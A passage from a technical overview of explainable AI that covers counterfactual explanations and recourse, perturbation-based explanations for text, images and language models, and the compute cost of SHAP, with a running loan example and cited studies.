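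| squared, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| squared, scaled by standard deviation | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| absolute, scaled by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

American grades normally stop at 4, so the first answer is impossible. A change of one grade point counts the same in the unscaled distance as a change of one exam point. The researchers also had to restrict race to its two recorded values, because the unrestricted search had returned a race of −0.3.

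### Explaining a decision and advising a person

The law student can't use the answer "if you were white and had scored 33.5" as advice, but it is valuable as an explanation because it shows that the prediction depended on race, which gives the student grounds to contest it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that the model ignores race. The white students' counterfactuals didn't change race, even though they came from the same network.

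Changing one field while holding the others constant makes sense when the aim is to understand or contest a decision. If a clerk typed the wrong income, correcting it doesn't change the savings field. This is one reason Wachter and colleagues left cause and effect out of the method.

Advice on getting a different decision, which researchers call recourse, must meet further conditions. The person must be able to make the change, the change must have the expected effect on the rest of their data, and the lender must still approve the result months later. In another example from Wachter and colleagues, a woman's diabetes risk score would have been 0.51 if her insulin level had been 154.3. She can't simply choose her insulin level, though this may still be a good explanation of the score.

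### Requirements added since 2017

Much of the later work adds conditions to the search, most of them meant to make counterfactuals usable as advice.

**Features that cannot change.** Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) list the permitted changes to each feature of a linear model, then use a solver to find the easiest combination that reverses the decision. The solver can also prove that no combination works. For example, if the second applicant is too ill to work, nothing they can do will get them this loan, and knowing this could spare them a year of saving in vain.

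**Plausibility.** A counterfactual can describe a person who couldn't exist. REVISE, a method from 2019, first trains a network to compress each record into a few numbers and reconstruct it. It then searches for a counterfactual by changing those numbers instead of the record itself, so the reconstructed record should resemble the training data. The method depends heavily on how well the network reconstructs records.

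**Diversity.** DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, finds several counterfactuals at once and rewards differences between them. For two counterfactuals at distance d, the reward is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at distance 1 and 0.94 at distance 3. The model being explained limits how diverse the counterfactuals can be. Everyone the loan model approves has a job and savings, so the first applicant's only other counterfactual is to gain savings and also clear the default, although clearing the default is unnecessary.

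**Feasible paths.** FACE, also from 2020, links past applicants to others like them and looks for a short chain that leads from the refused applicant to an approved one through well-populated regions of the data. The second applicant might first get a job, which raises the score to 0.4, and then build up savings, which raises it to 0.8. The lender should warn this applicant not to reapply after the first step, because a score of 0.4 would still be refused.

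Domnich (2025), in *Advancing Human-Centric Counterfactual Explanations in Explainable AI*, wants each feature to change in the direction a person would expect. A counterfactual that combined a large gain in savings with a small cut in income would fail this requirement even if it produced the desired prediction. In a separate study for the same thesis, more than 200 people rated counterfactuals on qualities such as feasibility, completeness and trust. These ratings are evidence of what people find acceptable, but they don't establish whether people could carry out the advice.

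**Causal effects.** Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2021) replace changes to the data with actions in the world, and account for each action's effects on other features. If a steady job normally leads to savings, the second applicant only needs to get the job. The ordinary counterfactual lists the job and the savings as two changes, and a lender that treated them as separate tasks would overstate the effort.

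The causal approach requires knowing what affects what, which often can't be determined from data alone. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce debt or whose debt may prevent saving. Both causal directions fit the data equally well, but the easiest action under each fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works in either case.

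Li and colleagues then simulated 1,000 people with 20 features and 20 possible causal accounts. When they accepted only actions expected to succeed under every account, they could advise 341 people, and the advice worked for 251. When they accepted actions expected to succeed under 80% of the accounts, they could advise 436 people, but the advice worked for only 184. Failures rose from 90 to 252. The looser rule lets an action fail under four of the 20 accounts, and the true account can be among those four.

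### How the methods compare

*Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 methods on up to 50 refused people from each of four datasets. The table gives some of the results for a neural network that predicts credit defaults from 20 features. CoGS is an evolutionary search, and ROAR is designed to survive changes to the model.

| Method | Decision reversed | Features changed | Distance from the person | Distance from real cases |
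|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| REVISE | 58% | 9.0 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 |
| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ROAR | 100% | 20.0 | 1.58 | 1.24 |

No method is best on every measure. The original search finds the counterfactuals closest to the person's data, but it fails for three people in ten, and it alters about eight features although it is designed to change few. CoGS changes little more than one feature, but its counterfactuals are less like real cases than FACE's. REVISE is designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, but they are slightly less like real cases than those from the original search. The averages leave out failures, so a method that fails on the hard cases can look better than it is. Each method was also run with its published settings, without tuning.

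Results also depend on the kind of model. On COMPAS data about re-arrest, a method called LARR reversed every decision of a linear model but none of a neural network's. The original search's success rate fell from 100% on the linear model to 74% on the neural network. ROAR changed all seven COMPAS features, apparently including race, sex and age group, which the benchmark was supposed to hold fixed. A lender should therefore test a method on its own model and check that the method respects its restrictions.

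### Many equally near answers

If the lender also accepted guarantors, the first applicant would have two counterfactuals, each requiring one change, so distance would give no reason to prefer either. The choice might depend on the search's random starting point, or on the lender, which could always recommend opening one of its own savings accounts.

More varied counterfactuals often require larger changes. Ahmed and colleagues asked for up to five counterfactuals for each refused applicant in German credit data, with a neural network as the model. DiCE and a method that selects from past cases both returned only distinct, successful counterfactuals. DiCE's were on average 1.07 apart and 1.10 from the applicant, while the other method's were 0.26 apart and 0.23 from the applicant.

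Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals. A person who can't find a guarantor can then try to save money instead, and the lender has less scope to steer the choice. But the list may still leave out the option that is easiest for a particular person.

### Closeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model classify it wrongly. Searching for one is essentially the same as searching for a counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest borrowing the algorithms used to find adversarial examples. In a photograph, the smallest change that reverses the classification is often invisible to a person. In a loan application, it might be a trivial adjustment to ten fields at once.

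Such a counterfactual is faithful because the model would change its decision. A developer would want to see it, since it exposes a weakness in the model. But it is poor advice, because following it would not make the applicant more creditworthy and the lender may well correct the weakness.

Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, therefore change the model instead of the search. During training, they repeatedly do the following:

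1. Search for counterfactuals of some training cases under the current model.
2. Compare the finished ones with real cases of the class they were aiming for, and penalise the model if it rates the artificial cases as more typical of that class.
3. Take unfinished counterfactuals, which have barely moved from the original, and train the model to keep their original labels.

Step 2 ignores any difference in a feature that can't change, such as age. This tends to make the model rely less on age and more on features people can change.

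The results on real tabular data are mixed. Compared with ordinary training, the average distance between counterfactuals and real cases fell by about 10% on a housing dataset and two credit datasets, with no significant change on census data. A second measure, which compares whole distributions, improved by 25% to 63% on these four datasets. The largest improvement, about 94%, was on an artificial dataset of concentric circles. With age held fixed, the change a person had to make shrank by 66% on one credit dataset but grew by 18% on the other. Altmeyer and colleagues think it grew because the model for that dataset required more plausible changes, which were larger. The method can help a lender that is about to train a model, but not an applicant or auditor dealing with an existing one.

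### Advice that retraining overturns

Suppose the first applicant spends a year building up savings. Meanwhile, the lender retrains its model and raises the threshold to 0.75. The applicant now scores 0.7 and is refused again, despite following the lender's advice. Clearing the default as well would have raised the score to 0.8.

Robust recourse tries to allow for this in advance. It looks for the change that is cheapest under the worst model the lender might plausibly adopt:

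min over x′, max over θ near θ₀: loss(f_θ(x′)) + λ · cost(x, x′)

where θ₀ stands for the current model's weights, θ for the future ones, and the loss is high when the future model would refuse x′. Researchers call the value of this sum the price of recourse. If the threshold could rise to 0.75, the robust advice for the first applicant is to gain savings and clear the default, which is two changes instead of one.

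ROAR, from 2021, solves this problem approximately. Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, give an exact method for models such as logistic regression. Suppose the weights can change by 0.1 in total. The worst case then puts the whole 0.1 on a single feature, so the program needs to solve only two easy problems per feature, one for an increase and one for a decrease. (They state the result for other ways of limiting the change too, but under most of those the worst case spreads over several features and the argument doesn't work.)

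The table gives the average objective value on the German credit data. These values are comparable only within a column, because λ differed between the two models.

| Change the advice must survive | Method | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 in total | new method | 0.68 | 1.60 |
| 0.1 in total | ROAR | 0.83 | 1.61 |
| 0.1 in every weight | earlier exact method | 0.80 | 65.52 |
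| 0.1 in every weight | ROAR | 0.99 | 64.26 |

For logistic regression, better optimisation lowers the price by about a fifth. For the neural network, the choice of method hardly matters, but the price is 40 times as high if every weight can change. That network has more than 25,000 weights, so changing each by 0.1 can produce a completely different model. A lender that wants robust advice should first decide which changes are realistic, perhaps by comparing its last few models.

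These figures don't show how much more a person must change to follow robust advice than ordinary advice. The credit results from Ahmed and colleagues give a rough idea, since ROAR's counterfactuals were more than nine times as far from the person as those from the original search. Part of that gap arises because the original search failed on 30% of people, who may have been the hardest to help.

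Robust methods can also fail when the model changes. Ahmed and colleagues also tested seven of them on German credit data and then on a model trained on a corrected version of the data. With neural networks, the share of people whose advice worked fell from 90% to 68% for ROAR, from 100% to 76% for RBR and from 92% to 42% for APAS. Only LARR, which had failed completely on COMPAS, stayed at 100%. One corrected dataset is a narrow test, but it shows that a lender shouldn't promise approval just because a method is described as robust. The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, even if the model changes.

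### Advice that other applicants overturn

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same, if the lender can fund only a limited number of loans. Suppose it lends to the highest-scoring quarter of applicants, which at first means the two rows of the loan table with both a job and savings. It then advises everyone with a job to build up savings, and they all do. Four of the eight rows now score 0.7 or 0.8. The lender can fund only the two that score 0.8, so it refuses the first applicant, who has reached 0.7.

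*Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates this kind of competition. New candidates arrive in each round, some rejected candidates give up, and others try to follow the advice and reapply. When the advice was to reach the most recent threshold, as is usual, only about 40% of those who did so and reapplied were accepted.

Their remedy has two parts, both trained by trial and error in the simulation. One chooses a target score high enough to remain sufficient for a set number of rounds. The other works out how a candidate can reach that score, favouring features that have proved easier to change. The system can make advice reliable for more than 80% of those who complete it, but the advice is then harder and fewer people complete it. Extending the guarantee from one round to five makes the advice harder still and reduces completion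 further. Adding a fixed margin to the last threshold also improved reliability, but at high reliability fewer people completed the advice than with the learned targets.

The 40% is not an estimate for any real lender, because the candidates were simulated and their features were independent of one another. But the underlying problem doesn't depend on the simulation. If a lender has ten loans to give and advises a hundred people, at least ninety won't get a loan, however good the advice is.

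### Unequal costs for different groups

Getting a favourable decision can require more changes from one group than from another, even if the model doesn't use group membership. In the loan model, a refused applicant who lacks either a job or savings needs one change, while an applicant who lacks both needs two. If 20% of refused applicants in one group lack both and 60% do in another, refused applicants need an average of 1.2 changes in the first group and 1.6 in the second. Comparing approval rates or error rates wouldn't measure this difference.

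When the model does use group membership, the gap can be larger. The Black law student's nearest counterfactual combined a higher exam score with a change of race. The counterfactuals that kept race the same were further away. Since the student could not change race, they would have needed more than the 33.5 points in the table.

The distance can also hide unequal effort. It counts €1,000 of new savings the same for everyone, although a person on a low income may need years to save it. Ceccon and colleagues try to be fair by giving all refused candidates similar target scores, but candidates who start further from the target still have more to do. An auditor who compares groups should therefore ask people how hard the recommended changes would be, or at least measure how long the changes take.

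### A better score without a better outcome

The first applicant could borrow money from a relative, show it to the lender as savings and return it after getting the loan. The score would rise to 0.7, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay. Even really saving the money may not make repayment more likely if, as in the earlier example, borrowers with savings repay more often only because their incomes are steadier.

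If many applicants follow such advice, savings will become a worse guide to repayment. The lender will notice more defaults and retrain the model to give savings less weight, and the same advice will then fail for later applicants. The people who followed it earlier may also be left with a loan they can't repay.

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2023) propose recommending only actions that improve the outcome itself. This requires knowing what causes people to repay, which is harder to establish than what raises a score. Checking that a counterfactual is plausible can't replace this causal knowledge, because an applicant can come to resemble past borrowers who repaid without sharing what made them repay.

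In the benchmark, the robustness tests and both simulations described above, advice succeeds if it changes the model's decision. None of them measures repayment. A lender could measure it by comparing the repayments of applicants approved after taking its advice with those of borrowers who had the same scores from the start. If the advised borrowers default more often, the advice is raising their scores more than their ability to repay.

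## Explaining text, images and language models

A film review or a photograph has no ready-made list of features, so before using LIME, SHAP or Anchors on one, the analyst has to divide it into units and decide what to give the model in place of a missing unit. These choices were easier for the loan application, because the form listed the features and "no savings" had an obvious opposite.

### Choosing the units

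The units of a text can be tokens (the words and word fragments a language model reads), whole words, sentences or documents. The units of an image are usually patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. Small units locate the evidence more precisely, but one alone seldom matters.

The choice can change the explanation even for a short sentence. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities that the review is favourable:

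| Text the classifier sees | Probability |
|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 0.9 |
| Her acting (gap) fails to impress | 0.1 |
| Her acting never (gap) to impress | 0.3 |
| Her acting (gap) (gap) to impress | 0.7 |

If "never fails" is one unit, it gets a SHAP value of +0.2. If the two words are separate units, "never" gets +0.2 and "fails" gets 0, because "fails" lowers the probability by 0.6 on its own and raises it by 0.6 after "never". A reader would conclude that "fails" is irrelevant, although hiding it changes the prediction from favourable to unfavourable.

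Some properties of an image or text don't belong to any unit. The sepia tint in Ribeiro and colleagues' example covers the whole photograph, so even smaller patches can't isolate it. The analyst could add "sepia tint" as a unit and switch it off by restoring neutral colours, but would first have to suspect that the tint affects the prediction. Word order and tone cause the same difficulty in text.

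### Filling the gaps

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, covered parts of photographs with black squares and ran them through ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Depending on which parts were covered, it labelled a flatworm a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. When they blacked out half of each photograph in a large collection, the squares shifted the predictions towards a few classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons.

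LIME fits its explanation to a model's predictions on images with some patches filled in. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours and compared the top patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed only slightly more than random lists would.

A vision transformer reads an image as a set of patches, so it can skip any that are removed. Its explanations then can't depend on a fill colour, so their consistency is automatic and doesn't show that they are right. Better evidence is that removing the patches LIME ranked highest changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing random patches, whereas for ResNet-50 the choice of patches made almost no difference. But skipping patches requires access to the model's code, which an outside auditor won't have.

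Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a model that finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when masks cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They apply a linear correction to the model's output scores, trained to make the prediction for a masked input match the prediction for the complete one. The correction needs only the output scores, and it improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings on brain scans. However, it is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour itself, and the resulting explanation describes the corrected model instead of the one in use.

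Filling a patch with its average colour can hide too little of it from the model, as the photograph of the Eskimo dog showed. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight colourings and found that average colours concealed less than any single colour did. The problem grew as patches got smaller, because small patches are already nearly uniform in colour.

Another option is to fill the gap with plausible content from an image generator. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) used LIME to explain why a classifier had labelled a photograph "band-aid". LIME ranked the band-aid first when they used generated fillings, but not with any of the eight simple fillings they tried, which included black and various average colours. The explanation from generated fillings is more plausible, and there is some evidence that it is also faithful, because the slope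 of the model's output pointed to the band-aid too.

When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, the generator used the slivers of red left at the edges to paint the rose hips back in, so the model still recognised them. Widening the mask by a few pixels fixed this. Explanations with generated fillings were also slightly less stable than those from ordinary LIME, perhaps because what the generator paints into one gap depends on which other patches are missing.

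Unrealistic replacements can still be informative. For Anchors, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced missing words with others of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. When they applied this to a model that answered questions about a photograph of a dog, the anchor for one answer was the single word "What". The model answered "dog" even to "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?", a fault that no sensible question would have exposed so clearly. Such replacements are a good choice for a developer looking for faults, but a poor one for someone who wants to know how the model treats ordinary questions.

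### Generating a counterfactual image

He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, describe a visual counterfactual as a minimally edited but realistic image that changes the prediction. To keep the result realistic and avoid the invisible changes of adversarial examples, most methods search only among images that a generator can produce. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, do this in five steps:

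1. A large pretrained vision model converts the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. A dictionary supplies directions in which the numbers can move. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one visible property.
3. The program moves the numbers along one direction, but no further than real photographs go.
4. A diffusion model, a generator that makes pictures by gradually removing noise, turns the new numbers back into an image.
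5. The original classifier scores that image, to confirm that the decision has changed.

The second step matters because properties tend to occur together. In a well-known collection of celebrity portraits, people with blond hair are often women wearing heavy makeup. A method with only one direction for "blond" may change all three properties, so nobody can tell which change reversed the decision.

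Bender and colleagues applied their method to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. An automatic labelling program gave the name "tracks" to one of the directions that reversed the classifier's decisions, but the before-and-after pictures showed that this direction corresponded to a central view down a receding track, which has nothing to do with the type of car. Retraining with these counterfactuals raised average accuracy across groups with and without the tracks from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing about a fifth of the errors.

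The generator that produces a counterfactual image has learned correlations from its own training data, and these can enter the explanation. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that when a user edits an image by typing an instruction, the generator relies on these correlations, so even a minor edit can bring unrelated changes. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) adds that a very realistic image may hide the evidence the classifier used. Suppose a classifier reacts to a scanner's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generator's training data contained few such labels, it may never draw one, and every counterfactual will show changes in the lungs instead.

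The analyst can detect some of the generator's own effect on the classifier by running the photograph through the generator without any edit and scoring the result. If the score differs from that of the original photograph, the generator is responsible for part of the change seen after an edit.

A method by He and Gori compares two sets of images, such as those of healthy people and patients, and swaps only what distinguishes them. It doesn't use the classifier at all, which they present as an advantage because the classifier's biases can't distort the results. But someone auditing a classifier is looking for those biases, and the images show only how the two groups differ, not which of those differences the classifier uses.

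### Turning a reply into a number

SHAP divides a number, such as a classifier's output, among the input features, but a language model's reply is text that may run to several hundred words. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) reports that there is no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text. Anyone who applies Shapley values to it has to decide what to measure, and that decision largely determines what the explanation means.

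Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, remove words from the prompt, have the model write a new reply, and measure how many words it shares with the original reply, counting rare words more. A prompt word's importance is the average similarity when the word is present minus the average when it is absent. (If the sample includes every combination equally, this gives a Banzhaf value, a relative of the Shapley value that weights coalitions differently.)

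Word overlap is a poor measure of whether two texts mean the same thing. When similarity is calculated from word counts on a scale from 0 to 1, "The loan is approved" scores 0.89 against "The loan is not approved" but only 0.20 against "We can lend you the money". An explanation that compares a model's outputs this way could therefore rate a prompt word as unimportant even though it reverses the decision.

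The evidence for TokenSHAP is also thin. Horovicz and Goldshmidt inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these got lower scores than the real words. The average gap was 0.033 with TokenSHAP and 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words. But random scores produced a gap of 0.017, when they should have produced roughly none, so about half of TokenSHAP's gap could be noise.

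Kang and colleagues keep the original reply fixed and measure how probable the model finds it after losing part of the prompt:

v(S) = (1/T) Σ log P(rₜ | x_S, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

Here x_S is the prompt with only the units in S, and r₁ to r_T are the tokens of the original reply. Scoring the original reply avoids the randomness of generating new ones, but the analyst needs the model's token probabilities, which some providers don't release. The score also depends on the reply's exact wording, so if a shorter prompt makes the model give the same answer in different words, the score falls as though the answer had changed.

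*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the reply's probability, but lets the missing token take any value in the vocabulary instead of deleting it. The prompt keeps its length, and the score shows how much this particular token helped produce the reply.

Averaging Shapley values over a whole reply can hide the part that matters, such as a single wrong date. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) therefore calculates separate Shapley values for each token in the replies of models that answer questions about images. The result is a table with a row for each part of the input and a column for each token. It could show, for example, that a description relies on the picture for its first few words and then continues with words that usually follow them.

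*Shapley in Context* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that Shapley values with a fixed filling reliably explain language models on financial text because they preserve properties that finance experts expect. This argument is reasonable when the model predicts a single score, but it leaves open how to score a long reply.

### Finding combinations of words

The "never fails" example also shows why a list of separate word scores isn't enough. If a is +1 when "never" is present and −1 when it is missing, and b does the same for "fails", then all four probabilities follow from

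Probability = 0.5 + 0.1a + 0.3ab

The pair of words has the largest effect. A 1,000-word text contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, so testing each one is not feasible.

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, assumes that only a few combinations of words matter much. It chooses which words to mask using error-correcting codes, which recover a message from a garbled transmission. The pattern of changes in the output then identifies the combinations with large effects without searching through them all. SPEX can handle about 1,000 units, while earlier methods for interactions were limited to about 20. It can fail if many combinations each matter a little.

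Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, estimate that SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model calls for 100 units. They noticed that when a combination of units mattered, most of the combinations left by removing one of its units mattered too, and they used this pattern to reduce the number of calls about tenfold. Boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs on masked text and extracts the important combinations from them.

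On tasks with 60 to 512 units, ProxySPEX predicted the models' outputs on masked inputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear formula with one weight per unit. SHAP did worse than always guessing the average, though the test is partly unfair because SHAP values aren't designed to predict such outputs. The test inputs were also missing about half their units, so a high score shows only that the explanation describes the model's behaviour on badly damaged text. The model may treat intact text differently. Matching the full explanation's accuracy took about 200 terms, far more than most people would read.

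Kang and colleagues also tested SPEX on questions that require facts from several articles. In one example with 128 sentences, the top three-way combination was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that people had only listed the sentences, without indicating how the facts combine. The match shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but is weaker evidence that it identified how they combine.

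In one trick question, a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, and the model must judge whether "You should not pull the lever" is true. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, got this wrong 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative values to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX gave a negative value to the combination of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever". This suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the puzzle, in which the trolley is heading towards the people. An analyst could test that idea by describing the same situation without those words.

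For prompts of many thousands of tokens, it is practical to test large units first, such as documents, and then divide only those that affect the output. This can miss a fact repeated in two documents, because removing either copy alone leaves the output unchanged.

### Asking the model for its own counterfactual

Users can also ask a language model directly what would have to be different for it to decide otherwise. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well seven models answered this question. They built three small datasets, each containing every combination of values for two to four features, such as a house's area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They had each model classify every row, so they knew exactly where its decisions changed. Then they asked the model for counterfactuals and submitted these to the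 same model in a new conversation.

When Mayne and colleagues asked language models for counterfactuals without further instructions, the models usually gave changes that reversed their own decisions but were much larger than necessary. The changes OpenAI's o3 gave always reversed its decision, but when it was asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it described the largest possible house, with the maximum of every feature. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, o3's counterfactuals succeeded only about 40% of the time.

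| o3's counterfactuals | Income | House prices | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess distance, no instruction | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Excess distance, smallest change requested | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exactly the smallest change, no instruction | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly the smallest change, when requested | 26.2% | 23.9% | 17.5% |

Excess distance is how much further than necessary the successful counterfactuals went, where 1 is the full span of the dataset. No model found the smallest change more than 32% of the time on any dataset. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording, so inconsistent decisions don't explain the failures.

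The failures are more dangerous, because a patient who hears that a blood pressure of 125 would have meant "low risk" cannot know that the model would still output "high risk".

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that larger models were better at writing counterfactuals that reversed their own decisions. They tested ten models on film reviews and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4% of the time and the largest 89%. Across all the tests, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

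This doesn't show that larger models have more accurate information about their own workings. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would reverse almost any model's classification of a review, so a model that writes well can succeed without that information. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits stayed to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked, so their results don't contradict those of Mayne and colleagues.

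They also found that a prompt can make an explanation look better but less faithful. They prompted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to first list the words behind its decision and then change only those. The share of its edits that fell on words people had marked as relevant rose from 43% to 60%, but the share of its counterfactuals that reversed its decision fell from 92% to 82%.

Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The remedy for any model is to treat its counterfactual as a suggestion and test it. The analyst submits it in a new conversation and, if the decision changes, undoes the edits one at a time to see which were necessary.

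### Questions that perturbation can answer

Perturbation works best on a language model when the question is narrow. Suppose a lender uses one to recommend approving or refusing loans, and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's name affects the recommendation. The auditor can submit the same file 100 times under each of two names. If the model recommends refusal 30 times under one name and 45 times under the other, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 28. This test doesn't require Shapley values, and both versions of the file are realistic. However, it covers only one file and two names, so the auditor would have to repeat it with others.

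The same approach can contradict a model's explanation of its own output. If the explanation attributes a refusal to low income, but the output is still a refusal after the auditor doubles the income, low income alone did not decide the case. If the output changes to an approval, income matters, but other factors may also have contributed to the refusal.

These methods can't show how the model gets from the prompt to the reply. Butler and colleagues treat "what combinations of inputs matter?" as a separate question from how the model computes with them, which researchers study by examining the network's internal parts. The two questions are harder to separate for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. If the analyst keeps the reasoning fixed and masks the prompt, the prompt may seem to matter little, because the reasoning already repeats what the model needs. If the model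 generates new reasoning each time, the answer may change because the reasoning happened to differ, and the analyst needs many repetitions to separate that from the effect of the masked words.

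## What explanations cost to compute

Testing whether an applicant's name affects a recommendation took 200 runs of the model, 100 for each name. An explanation that covers every feature usually takes many more. With a small model, these runs take almost no time, but with a slow model or millions of cases, the running time can make some methods impractical.

### Counting model calls

For SHAP on a black box, the cost is roughly

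Model calls = cases × coalitions × background rows

Computing the refused applicant's exact values took 1 × 8 × 8 = 64 calls. Twenty features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, coalitions. With 100 background rows, exact values for one applicant would take about 105 million calls, so analysts cap the number of coalitions. A cap of 1,024 reduces the total to 102,400 calls.

Hwang and colleagues used this budget on 9,000 cases from a credit dataset. One run took about 24 hours on an NVIDIA L40S, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, which is 9.6 seconds per case, or about 10,700 calls a second. Measuring how much the explanations vary over five runs takes five days. The dataset has only ten features, so the budget covers all 1,024 possible coalitions. With 20 features, the same budget would cover about one coalition in a thousand.

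Background rows cost as much as coalitions. If a single run used all 36,000 training rows instead of 100, the formula gives 360 days.

The table applies the measured speed to the other methods, for one case with 20 yes/no features.

| Method | Model calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual, trying every set of one or two changes | 210 | 0.02 seconds |
| LIME with its default sample | 5,000 | 0.5 seconds |
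| KernelSHAP, 1,024 coalitions and 100 rows | 102,400 | 9.6 seconds |
| Exact SHAP, 100 rows | 104,857,600 | 2.7 hours |

Anchors has no fixed number of calls, because it keeps sampling until it is confident enough about a rule.

The time an explanation takes depends as much on the model's speed as on the method. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes for an image network. Ten years later, Yu and colleagues timed Anchors at 0.18 seconds per case for boosted trees predicting income and 8.5 seconds for a random forest on the same data. Explaining a prediction took 61 seconds for a photograph and 513 seconds for a film review with a language model. At that rate, explaining all 2,100 reviews would take more than 12 days. Reusing earlier rules cut calls to the language model by 87% and used about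 3 MB of extra memory on average.

When a counterfactual can also change numbers such as income, a solver can find the smallest change for some models. Vidal and Ferry note that such problems are hard in general but often manageable in practice, because the leading solvers have become a thousand to a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware.

### When exact SHAP values are feasible

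Exact SHAP values can be computed faster for some models. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved that when features are independent, computing SHAP values and computing the model's average output are equally hard. Their procedure finds the average output for a modest number of artificial populations that differ in how common the applicant's own values are. It then solves linear equations for the totals that Shapley's formula needs, without listing the coalitions.

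The average prediction is easy to compute for linear regression, because it equals the formula's output for the average applicant. For a decision tree, an analyst multiplies each leaf's score by the share of applicants who reach it and adds the results. Logistic regression uses a curve to convert its sum into a probability, so the average applicant's probability generally differs from the average probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that computing the average probability is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. No known method for such problems avoids exponential growth in running time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. An analyst can avoid this problem by explaining the log-odds, which are a plain sum.

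*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to related features and to both ways of filling in absent features. The table combines the two papers' results.

| Output to explain | Independent features | Related features, independent filling | Related features, conditional filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, or the score from a tree or a set of trees | feasible | feasible | hard |
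| Class chosen by a vote among trees | hard | hard | hard |
| Probability from logistic regression, or a neural network's output | hard | hard | hard |

A lender whose model is a set of decision trees can compute exact SHAP values for the score, but may not be able to for the decision if the trees vote on it. For neural networks, computing exact values is hard even when the background data is a single reference case.

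Exact values are still feasible for some models. Marzouk and colleagues cite a proof of this by Arenas and colleagues for certain logical circuits when features are independent. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves the same for binarized neural networks, whose internal values have only two levels, if their width and connection density stay within fixed limits.

"Hard" describes the worst case as the number of features grows. With ten features, an analyst can evaluate any model on all 1,024 coalitions.

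### What TreeSHAP exploits

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) introduced TreeSHAP, the first algorithm for computing SHAP values for tree models whose running time doesn't grow exponentially. They estimated that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time on their kidney-disease data, and more than three years with feature interactions included.

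The loan model can be written as two trees. The first splits on whether the applicant has a job and, if so, on savings. Its three leaves give 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The second tree subtracts 0.1 for a past default.

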